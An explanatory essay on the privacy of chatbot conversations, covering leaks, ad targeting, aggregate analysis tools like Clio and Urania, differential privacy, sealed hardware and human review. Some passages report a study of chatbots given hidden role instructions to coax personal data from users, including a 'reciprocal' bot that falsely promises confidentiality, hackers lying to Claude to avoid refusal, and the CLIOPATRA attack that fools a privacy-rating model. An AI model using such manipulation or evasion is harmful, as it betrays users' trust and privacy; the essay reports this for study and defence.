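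The same person had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on a much larger effort to intimidate and silence Chinese dissidents abroad, which involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. These requests left a record of the secret campaign on a foreign company's servers, and OpenAI's investigators matched some of the activities described to real activity online, including a false rumour that one dissident had died.

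This user had an unusual reason to be honest, so the case is weak evidence that chat logs will generally give wrongdoers away. The report had to be accurate, and the user had nothing to gain by lying to the software that edited it. Somebody who wants a chatbot's help with an attack has good reason to lie, because the truth might lead it to refuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had told Claude they were employees of a legitimate security company testing its defences. Threat reports also cover only the people whom providers caught, so they would miss a propagandist who was careful enough to edit the report by hand.

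A provider's findings also depend on what it looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. They were therefore more likely to notice a propagandist's diary than a suicidal user's. Looking for distress as well means reviewing many more messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read.

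### How confidences get out without a court

Courts and police can demand chat logs, and staff or contractors may read them, but what people confide can also escape in other ways.

The most obvious risk is a security failure. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, had left a database on the internet that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz alerted the company.

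A hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 began demanding money from the patients themselves, threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. Chat logs would work at least as well for this kind of extortion, since they contain the person's exact words.

Users can also publish their own chats by accident. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that let search engines find the shared chat. That July, journalists at Fast Company found thousands of these chats through Google, some of them about mental health, sex or abuse. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a share button, many without knowing that it would put the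 chat on a public page.

Ticking a box is a form of consent, but probably a weak one here, because someone who shares a chat with a sister is thinking about her and may not consider who else could read it.

### Advertising based on chats

Advertisers would like to know what people tell chatbots, because people often describe a problem before they buy something to solve it. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads and posts people see on its platforms, though it said it would exclude conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It said advertisers would not see users' conversations and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

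These exclusions should prevent the crudest uses, such as showing an advertisement for antidepressants beside a conversation about despair. They work less well for facts that users only imply. A user might mention poor sleep, a cancelled holiday and an argument about money without using an obvious health term. Wang and colleagues found that a model could often infer a diagnosis from this kind of casual talk, and an advertising system might pick up the same pattern even if nobody had labelled it.

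Advertisers could also infer what people confide to chatbots without reading their chats. If a company pays to reach people who have been asking about debt, it can guess that anyone who clicks on its advertisement has money troubles. If that person then fills in an order form, the company can link the guess to a name.

### Chatbots built to extract personal data

All of these routes begin with something the user chose to say. A dishonest developer could instead build a chatbot that gets people to say more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in a randomised experiment with 502 people recruited through Prolific.

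The researchers wrote four sets of hidden instructions and ran each on three language models, making 12 chatbots. Each participant talked to one chatbot about any topic they liked, knowing only that the study was about their experience of it. Afterwards the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let participants withdraw their data. Software then counted every piece of personal information in the conversations, using a list of 103 categories.

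| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal data it drew | Confirmed cases of false data (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Least, often none | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information | Most | 16 |
| User-benefits | Helped with a request, then asked | About as much as the direct chatbot | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Sympathised, told stories about other people, promised confidentiality, then asked | Less than the direct chatbot, more than the benign one | 4 |

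The last column comes from a check on 70 people who had admitted giving false information. Zhan and colleagues compared what these people told the chatbot with their Prolific records and could confirm 40 cases.

The paper's summary calls the reciprocal approach the most effective, although the direct and user-benefits chatbots collected more data. That makes sense if effectiveness includes going unnoticed. Participants thought the direct and user-benefits chatbots asked for too much and rated them a greater privacy risk. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot as much as the benign one and lied to it about as rarely. One participant said its way of talking "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

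The reciprocal chatbot exploited the reasons people confide in machines. It seemed non-judgemental and promised confidentiality, but participants had no way to check that promise.

In a separate comparison, Zhan and colleagues asked people to fill in a form before the chat in return for a more personal experience. Only 24% gave any personal data on the form, whereas more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed some. This may be partly because people only have to ignore a form once, but have to keep deflecting a chatbot that asks again with every reply.

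The experiment is weaker evidence about secrets, because participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned health conditions or income. Counting data points also gives a hobby the same weight as an illness. But age, country and job title help identify a person, so a chatbot that collects them could link a later confession to a name.

Building such a chatbot takes little skill. The models refused when the researchers simply told them to collect personal data, but complied once the instructions gave them a role that made the questions seem appropriate. Several platforms let outsiders publish a chatbot by writing instructions of this kind, and OpenAI's store alone had more than three million.

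### A rough estimate of expected harm

For any of these routes, three quantities determine how much harm a person should expect:

expected harm = chance that someone gets access × chance that they can tell whose words they are × damage if they can

Take the person who typed *I have been drinking before work*, and suppose that they teach at a school. All the numbers here are illustrative. Say there is a 1% chance each year that an outsider obtains the chat, a 30% chance that the outsider can work out who wrote it, and a loss of $50,000 if the school finds out. The expected harm is

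0.01 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $150 a year.

If the outsider also obtains the account name, the 30% becomes 100% and the expected harm rises to $500. If the provider deletes the chat after a month instead of a year, the chance of access falls to about a twelfth of what it was, and the original $150 falls to $12.50.

With the same numbers, storing many people's secrets at one company makes leaks rarer but much larger. Suppose a million people have each confided something equally damaging. If each has a separate therapist, and each therapist's notes have a 1% chance of leaking each year, about 10,000 people's notes leak annually. Readers identify 3,000 of those people, and the damage comes to $150 million. If one company holds all million records and has a 1% chance of a total breach each year, the expected annual damage is also $150 million. But on average, 99 years out of 100 pass without a breach,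 and in the other year 300,000 people lose a total of $15 billion. People could easily mistake many years without a breach for proof that the records are safe.

Using averages in the formula will often understate the harm, because the details that make a confession damaging also tend to reveal who made it. Suppose half of all leaked chats are bland, with a 10% chance that the user is identified and $1,000 of damage if so, and half are intimate, with a 50% chance and $9,000 of damage. Multiplying the average chance (30%) by the average damage ($5,000) gives an expected harm of $1,500 per leaked chat. Calculating each half separately gives $100 for the bland chats and $4,500 for the intimate ones, an average of $2,300.

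The formula also leaves out the harm that occurs when nobody reads a chat. A provider that deleted every chat immediately and let no one read them would reduce the expected harm from exposure to nearly zero, but it would have no chance of noticing a user who had told only the chatbot that they were planning suicide.

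## Monitoring conversations without people reading them

A provider might search its chats to learn how many users talk about suicide and whether that number is rising, or to find a particular user who is planning suicide that night. Software can do some of both without anyone reading the chats. But stronger privacy protections for the users being counted make a tool less useful for finding any one of them.

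Providers can count with aggregate analysis, which is the automated study of many conversations and reports only patterns across groups of users. To find one person, they need classifiers, which label conversations individually.

### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for aggregate analysis. Suppose a nurse in Leeds tells Claude that she has been drinking before her shifts and can't face telling her manager. If her chat is in the sample, Clio processes it in five steps.

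1. A small, cheap model reads the chat and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything identifying, so the answer might be "The user wants advice about drinking before work." Ordinary code adds simple features, such as the number of messages.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to answers with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the chats into groups.
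3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to omit private details.
5. A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means that the description might narrow things down to a few thousand people.

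Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad subject and move to narrower ones. In research use, the analyst sees descriptions and counts but never the nurse's words. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### How well it sorts and how well it hides

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about worrying subjects, such as making drugs or glorifying violence, it was 84% accurate. The researchers attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the chats it wrote worse.

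The lower figure is the better guide to how Clio would handle confessions, though it may still be too high. Claude wrote each test chat to fit one topic, whereas a real user may ask for help with a CV and later start talking about a breakdown. When staff compared 200 real chats with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations omitted some of the user's requests.

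In the privacy test, a model checked 5,000 real conversations for private information at three stages. It found some in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. This is encouraging, but the last result rests on a much smaller sample because each group contains many chats. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, the test covered about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

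### Opening the tool to outsiders

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only the grouped results.

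According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff read every group description before releasing it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

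The pilot also showed that Claude's answers depend on how a researcher words the question. Anthropic concedes that the resulting errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The outside teams practiced on a public collection of chats that they could check, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

Anthropic warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. This mistake would be easy to make when studying distress. If a researcher asked Claude what was troubling each user, it could report a problem even when someone had only requested a soup recipe, and the published figures would exaggerate how many people were unhappy. Researchers can prevent this by letting the model answer "nothing notable".

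### Why a written summary carries no guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on models following an instruction to omit private information. They usually do, but nobody can prove that they always will. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* adds that this kind of protection may fail as the models change.

The privacy risk comes partly from publishing text. *CanaryBench* (2026) points out that a count or an average can't reproduce someone's phone number, but a summary can if the summarising software copies from the conversations. Setting a minimum group size doesn't solve this, because a description of 100 chats about drinking at work may still name a hospital that only one of them mentioned.

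In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could use Clio to learn a person's disease. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, so no real user was at risk. In each of 100 runs, they hid the target's invented medical chat among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add chats to the pool, and could read the finished descriptions.

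A language model that guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The table shows how the attack performed when the copy of Clio ran on different model families. The last two columns describe a cautious attacker who answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct when the attacker always guessed | Chats on which a cautious attacker answered | Share of those answers that were correct |
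|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of chats with the Qwen models, which is the paper's headline result. The figure was 17% with the Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions. The success rate also fell as the pool of chats grew. With the Claude models and a pool of 100,000 chats, the cautious attacker, knowing five symptoms, got an answer for only 2% of targets, but every answer was right.

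The final privacy check performed worse. Annamalai and colleagues gave the rating model 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it passed all of them, giving more than half a perfect 5. Its generated explanation was that age, gender and symptoms were too general to identify anyone, although the combination had done so. This also weakens Anthropic's own privacy test, because Anthropic relied on the same kind of rating to conclude that the descriptions were clean.

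Anthropic considers attacks with planted chats possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and get past human review. The target's chat would also have to be in the sample, which the attacker can't ensure by planting chats. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already run large numbers of automated accounts.

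Both sides may be right. The attack looks hard to carry out on the live system, mainly because of the sampling. But once the chats were in the sample, the protections meant to keep the disease out of the description often failed.

### What differential privacy promises

Instead of asking whether a result looks private, differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E,

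Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here Pr means probability, and M must involve some randomness. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. When δ (delta) is zero, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. That limit is about 1.1 times for ε = 0.1, 2.7 times for ε = 1, and 22,000 times for ε = 10. A δ above zero is a tiny allowance for results that break the limit.

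Suppose a provider wants to publish how many users discussed drinking before work. If it counts each user once, one person can change the count by at most 1. The provider can then meet the definition of differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−εt). At ε = 1, the average size of the noise is 1, and it stays within 3 of zero about 95% of the time.

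| True number of users | Published number, 19 times in 20 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Between 997 and 1,003 | 0.1% |
| 3 | Between 0 and 6 | 33% |

Both groups get the same protection. If the nurse is one of the three, the published number will be 3 or more 50% of the time. Without her, the true count is 2, and the published number will be 3 or more 18.4% of the time. The first probability is about 2.7 times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. If her manager already thought there was a 10% chance that she was in the data, seeing the published number could raise that to 23% at most. At ε = 10, which gives her almost no protection, it could raise it to more than 99.9%.

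The noise that protects the nurse also makes the small count nearly useless, but it leaves the large one almost exact. A system can also withhold any group whose noisy count falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 20, the group of 3 would appear about once in 48 million attempts.

### Urania

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies this to chatbot logs. As in Clio, a model first summarises each conversation and a program converts the summary into numbers. Urania then finds the centres of groups of similar conversations with a version of k-means that adds noise, and does not publish which group each conversation belongs to. It also adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that look too small.

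Urania differs from Clio mainly in how it describes a group. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Another model then writes the description from those keywords alone. It can't copy the name of the nurse's hospital because it never sees her chat. No later processing of a differentially private result can weaken the privacy guarantee, so the guarantee holds even if this last model ignores its instructions.

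This protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats at several settings and counted how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Each ε in the table is the total across all steps.

| Total ε | Most that one chat can multiply the chance of a result | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
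| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |

These multipliers are worst cases, and a typical chat has far less influence. Still, Liu and colleagues' "high privacy" setting allows a multiplier of 150 and loses more than 90% of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest, largely because the noisy version of k-means placed many centres where there were no chats.

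The descriptions also became vaguer. When somebody asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", presumably because its keyword list didn't include "Russian". A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions 62 to 70% of the time, but it rated both systems poorly, with averages below 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

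Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether one sensitive chat was present among 100. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The detector scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With only 200 runs for each system, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

CLIOPATRA is a tougher test of Urania. At ε = 25, which is a very weak formal privacy guarantee, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time with the Claude models, down from 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time. Even this little noise made the attacker unsure, because Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the group had.

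Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. If ε is 1 for a single conversation, it is effectively 10 for someone who has confided in ten of them, and those users have the most to lose. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Google now uses Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to image requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. These requests are sensitive because users' pictures often show themselves or their families, but Urania suits the study because the researchers wanted only broad trends. *SHIP* (2026) compares several newer ways of drawing insights from text under strict differential privacy, with Urania among the baselines.

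### Why the guarantee prevents a rescue

Suppose a provider wants a differentially private alarm (ε = 1) that names any user who is in danger. If the alarm names a user 90% of the time after they describe a plan to kill themselves, differential privacy requires it to name the same user at least 33% of the time (90% divided by 2.7) even if they never had that conversation. This applies to every user, so the alarm would have to name about a third of the people who hadn't described such a plan.

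To cut those false alarms to one user in 1,000, the provider would need an ε of at least 6.8, which lets a single chat make a result 900 times as likely. No algorithm can avoid this, because the guarantee means that a result hardly depends on any one person, so it can't reveal that a particular person needs help.

The same conflict arises with Clio, which has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case of misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. In one such investigation, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. Each chat looked harmless, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation,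 and Anthropic removed the accounts.

In that mode, staff use Clio to decide where to look, and people then read some of the chats. The mode uses most of the same machinery as the research version but has few of its protections, so evidence that the research version is private doesn't apply here.

Aggregate analysis can still help people in danger indirectly. A provider could learn that conversations about self-harm had doubled after it released a new model, or that the chatbot often changed the subject when users mentioned abuse, and could fix the model without identifying any users. The fix would come too late for people whose conversations had already taken place.

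### Classifiers that act inside the chat

Differential privacy limits what other people can learn from a result. If only the user sees the result, it can depend entirely on what that user wrote without revealing anything to anyone else. A classifier can therefore detect that someone is suicidal and show them a crisis line without any employee learning about it.

Such a classifier reads the latest message, usually with some of the conversation before it, and produces a score for a risk such as suicide. If the score passes a threshold, the software acts. During the chat, it can stop a reply before the user sees it, pass the conversation to a more careful model, or display a phone number. The classifier can also run later on stored logs, using a whole conversation or several weeks of conversations, but the user may have left the chat by then.

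Mistakes also do less harm when the system responds only inside the chat. A novelist who is shown a crisis line number while writing a death scene loses a few seconds, but a police visit could do real harm. When few users are in danger, most alarms can be false even if the classifier is good, so a provider can set a lower threshold for showing the number than for alerting another person.

The weakness is that the user has to act, and Sophie Rottenberg may never have contacted the crisis line that ChatGPT suggested. A classifier that leaves no record also can't detect that somebody is getting slightly worse every night for a month, unless the software retains information from earlier chats.

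In July 2026, Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) adds that the company was also introducing emergency response features for teenagers. An automatic alert can go out without an employee reading the chat, but the teenager still loses control over who knows about the conversation.

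Clio has helped Anthropic find systematic mistakes in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning a sample of conversations was and compared its ratings with the classifiers' labels. The two mostly agreed across groups of chats (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of the chats in a group described as unconstrained fictional role play with sensitive themes.

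That comparison treats one automated judgement as the truth to test another, so some of the apparent mistakes may be Claude's. It also concerns breaches of Anthropic's rules, not distress, though role play would probably cause trouble for a distress classifier too.

Software can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The case involved contractors rather than ordinary users confiding in a chatbot, and the filters had nothing to do with suicide, but the gap lasted eleven months. A provider that relies on classifiers because nobody reads the chats needs another way to notice when the classifiers are off, such as sending test messages that should always trigger them.

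### Keeping the text from the provider

Even with all of this, the provider can still read the chats if it changes its mind. A stronger approach is to build the service so that the provider can't read them. Ordinary encryption isn't enough. As Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the text sits unencrypted in memory while the model processes it.

The simplest alternative is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The provider sees nothing unless the app sends it something, and a classifier on the device can still show a crisis line. The device could also store last week's chats without anybody else holding them. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes AI features as less concerning when they run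 entirely on the device. But some features need more computing power than a phone has, so they run on a company's server.

Sealed server hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is designed to give a server some of the privacy of a phone. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so that even the server's administrators can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program that is running, a step called attestation. If the program matches a published version, the device encrypts the message so that only that program can decrypt it.

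Sealed hardware also makes end-to-end encryption possible with a chatbot. In an encrypted messaging app, only the people talking hold the keys, and the company passes along text it can't read. With a chatbot, the company's model is at the other end and has to read the message. Sealed hardware lets the model read the message while keeping the text from the company.

| Design | Can the provider read the chat? | Can software show a crisis line? | Can staff check on a user? |
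|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model on the user's device | No, unless the app sends it | Yes, on the device | No |
| Sealed server hardware | No, if the hardware and program are sound | Yes, if the classifier runs inside | Only if the program can release the chat |
| Encrypted messages between people | No | Only on their own devices | No |

Even with sealed hardware, a provider would normally still know which account connected and when. It could infer something about a user from a long session at three in the morning without seeing any of the text.

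Several companies now offer sealed processing. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its more powerful models on Google's own AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the system uses AMD hardware to encrypt and isolate memory. Google says the design aims to make user data unavailable to anyone but the user. In September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, introduced a version for businesses. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the full software so outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

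Brave, which makes a web browser, followed in October with end-to-end encrypted chat in its assistant, Leo. The encryption applies to conversations with one model, GLM, according to *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*. In *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, a Russian report on the design, Antipov (2026) says that even Brave isn't supposed to see users' requests, but cautions that privacy is not yet absolutely guaranteed.

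In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from sealed hardware made by Intel and AMD. It needed physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. Few criminals can get into a data centre, but the company that owns it can, and the hardware is meant to keep that company from reading the data. Sealed hardware therefore protects well against a curious employee or a change in the privacy policy, but less well against a provider determined to break its promise.

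Attestation has a similar limit. It shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read that program and confirm it doesn't copy chats elsewhere. Few users could do this, so in practice they rely on outside experts to check, and on the provider to publish enough for the experts to do so.

Combining sealed hardware with differential privacy lets a provider gather statistics on data it can't read. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which many devices encrypt their data and upload it to sealed hardware. A language model analyses the data there, and only results with added noise come out. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* says that outsiders can inspect the whole server-side process. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes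 a design that adds a cryptographic method of combining users' data, so that privacy doesn't depend on the hardware alone.

Google could use a system like this to learn that thousands of people had asked about drinking before work, but not to look up the nurse. The system also couldn't send her help, except through a classifier that ran alongside the model and showed its messages only to her.

A provider could write an exception into the sealed program that releases a chat to staff whenever its risk score passes a very high threshold. Outside experts could check the rule, and users could know about it before typing anything. But the privacy of the whole system would then depend on the classifier that produces the score. Every false alarm would expose someone who had been told nobody could read their words.

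In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta AI on WhatsApp. *Meta Introduces Incognito Chat* (Mazi, 2026) describes it as ideal for sensitive topics. Two months later, Meta announced the alerts to parents. Unless Meta keeps teenagers out of the private mode, it must decide whether a suicidal message there stays private or reaches a parent.

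## Whether people should read the conversations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have people read some of their users' conversations, for two reasons. Quality review is meant to improve the model. Anthropic describes a common method, in which the model writes several replies to one prompt and reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply they rated highly. Safety review focuses on the user. Software flags a conversation, perhaps because it seems to describe a planned attack, and a reader decides whether the software was right.

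| | Quality review | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Which chats people read | A sample of ordinary ones | Ones that software has flagged |
| What the reader judges | The chatbot's replies | The user's behaviour |
| Does the provider need to know whose chat it is? | No | Yes, if it is going to act |
| Can the user refuse? | Usually, through a setting | No |

For quality review, a provider can usually substitute one person's chat for another's. If a nurse doesn't want a stranger to read that she drinks before her shifts, the provider can use somebody else's chat. The provider can't do this for safety review, because the relevant chat is the one written by the person planning an attack.

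### Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Internal documents showed them teaching ChatGPT not to present itself as a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less ready to flatter users and agree with them. This work matters to people who confide in chatbots because several lawsuits partly blame an earlier, more sycophantic model for users' suicides.

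The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that contractors also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. If the nurse had used ChatGPT, her chat might mention only drinking and night shifts, but the summary might suggest that she lives in Leeds.

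OpenAI removes personal details with a program called Privacy Filter. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test it found 98% of the details it should have found. If it misses 2% of details at random, the chance that at least one survives in a chat containing ten of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

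OpenAI uses a specially trained version of Privacy Filter internally, which may do better, but real chats may be harder than the test. The bigger problem is that an employer, a job or an illness doesn't clearly fit any of the eight categories, and those are the details a colleague would recognise. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only with chats from users who allow it. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's contractors had seen users' personal information. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access some personal information.

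Cox asked someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts whether users know that people read their chats. The person said no, and doubted that users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing the chats.

A determined user could have learned from an OpenAI help page that staff or contractors may open chats to improve its models, among other reasons. But users who wanted to know about training might have gone instead to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and neither the March 2026 version nor the one online in June mentioned human readers. The June version also warned that if a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down because the chatbot was unkind about their divorce probably doesn't expect the click to let OpenAI train on the whole conversation.

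Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### What changed after the voice-assistant reports

Apple faced a similar scandal in July 2019, when a whistleblower told The Guardian that Apple's contractors listened to a small proportion of recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, to grade its responses. Siri had often started recording by accident. Silicon Republic quotes the whistleblower's account of what the contractors overheard, including "confidential medical information, drug deals and recordings of couples having sex".

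According to the law firm Beasley Allen, a contractor in Cork, Ireland, supplied 300 people to transcribe and rate 1,000 recordings a shift. If each person handled that many in eight hours, they had about 29 seconds per recording. MacSurfer's *Apple contractors hear confidential details from Siri, a whistleblower claims* reports that Amazon and Google also employed people to listen to recordings from their assistants.

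Apple suspended the grading and apologised. Its *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) says that reviewers had heard less than 0.2% of Siri requests. Apple promised to stop keeping audio by default, to grade recordings only from users who opted in, to let only its own employees listen, and to work to delete accidental recordings.

These were substantial changes, but Apple planned to keep using computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. Discarding a voice assistant's audio at least removes the person's voice and the sounds in the room. Discarding audio wouldn't help much when someone types a confession to ChatGPT, because the conversation is already text.

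Google makes a similar distinction today, protecting audio more than text. By default, it doesn't use audio from Gemini to improve its services, but users have to turn off a setting to keep their typed chats out of quality review. As of December 2026, OpenAI hadn't adopted Apple's opt-in rule, and users still had to opt out.

### The duty to inform users in Europe

A provider may have to tell users about contractors even if the contractors can't identify them. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. An EU banking agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify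 them, regardless of whether the recipient can.

Constantin concludes that OpenAI owed European users this information when it collected their chats, even if a contractor in North America could never find out who wrote them. That seems right, but the ruling is about telling people, which is much easier than getting their permission. A company could comply by putting a clear sentence in its privacy notice and continue reviewing chats. The case didn't address whether OpenAI's existing notices are clear enough.

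### How rare threats produce false alarms

The main difficulty for safety review is that very few people are planning violence. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, one in a million of them is planning an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of these people but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The rates are illustrative.

- Planners: 900,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 900
- Planners whom the classifier flags: 900 × 0.90 = 810
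- Other users whom it flags: 899,999,100 × 0.001 ≈ 900,000

The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, but only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning harm, so contacting the police about every flag would be absurd.

If human readers then recognised 90% of the real planners and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others, they would confirm 729 planners and about 9,000 harmless people, or about 12 false accusations for every correct one. That is a large improvement, but to achieve it, strangers would have read the private chats of 900,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

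The provider could instead use a stricter classifier, which catches only 60% of planners but wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000. The table compares the two classifiers, assuming the same readers spend five minutes on each flagged user.

| | Original classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users whose chats people read | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| Planners whom readers confirm | 729 | 486 |
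| Harmless users whom readers wrongly confirm | 9,000 | 90 |
| Share of confirmed users who are planners | 7.5% | 84% |
| Planners missed altogether | 171 | 414 |
| Hours of reading | 75,000 | 800 |

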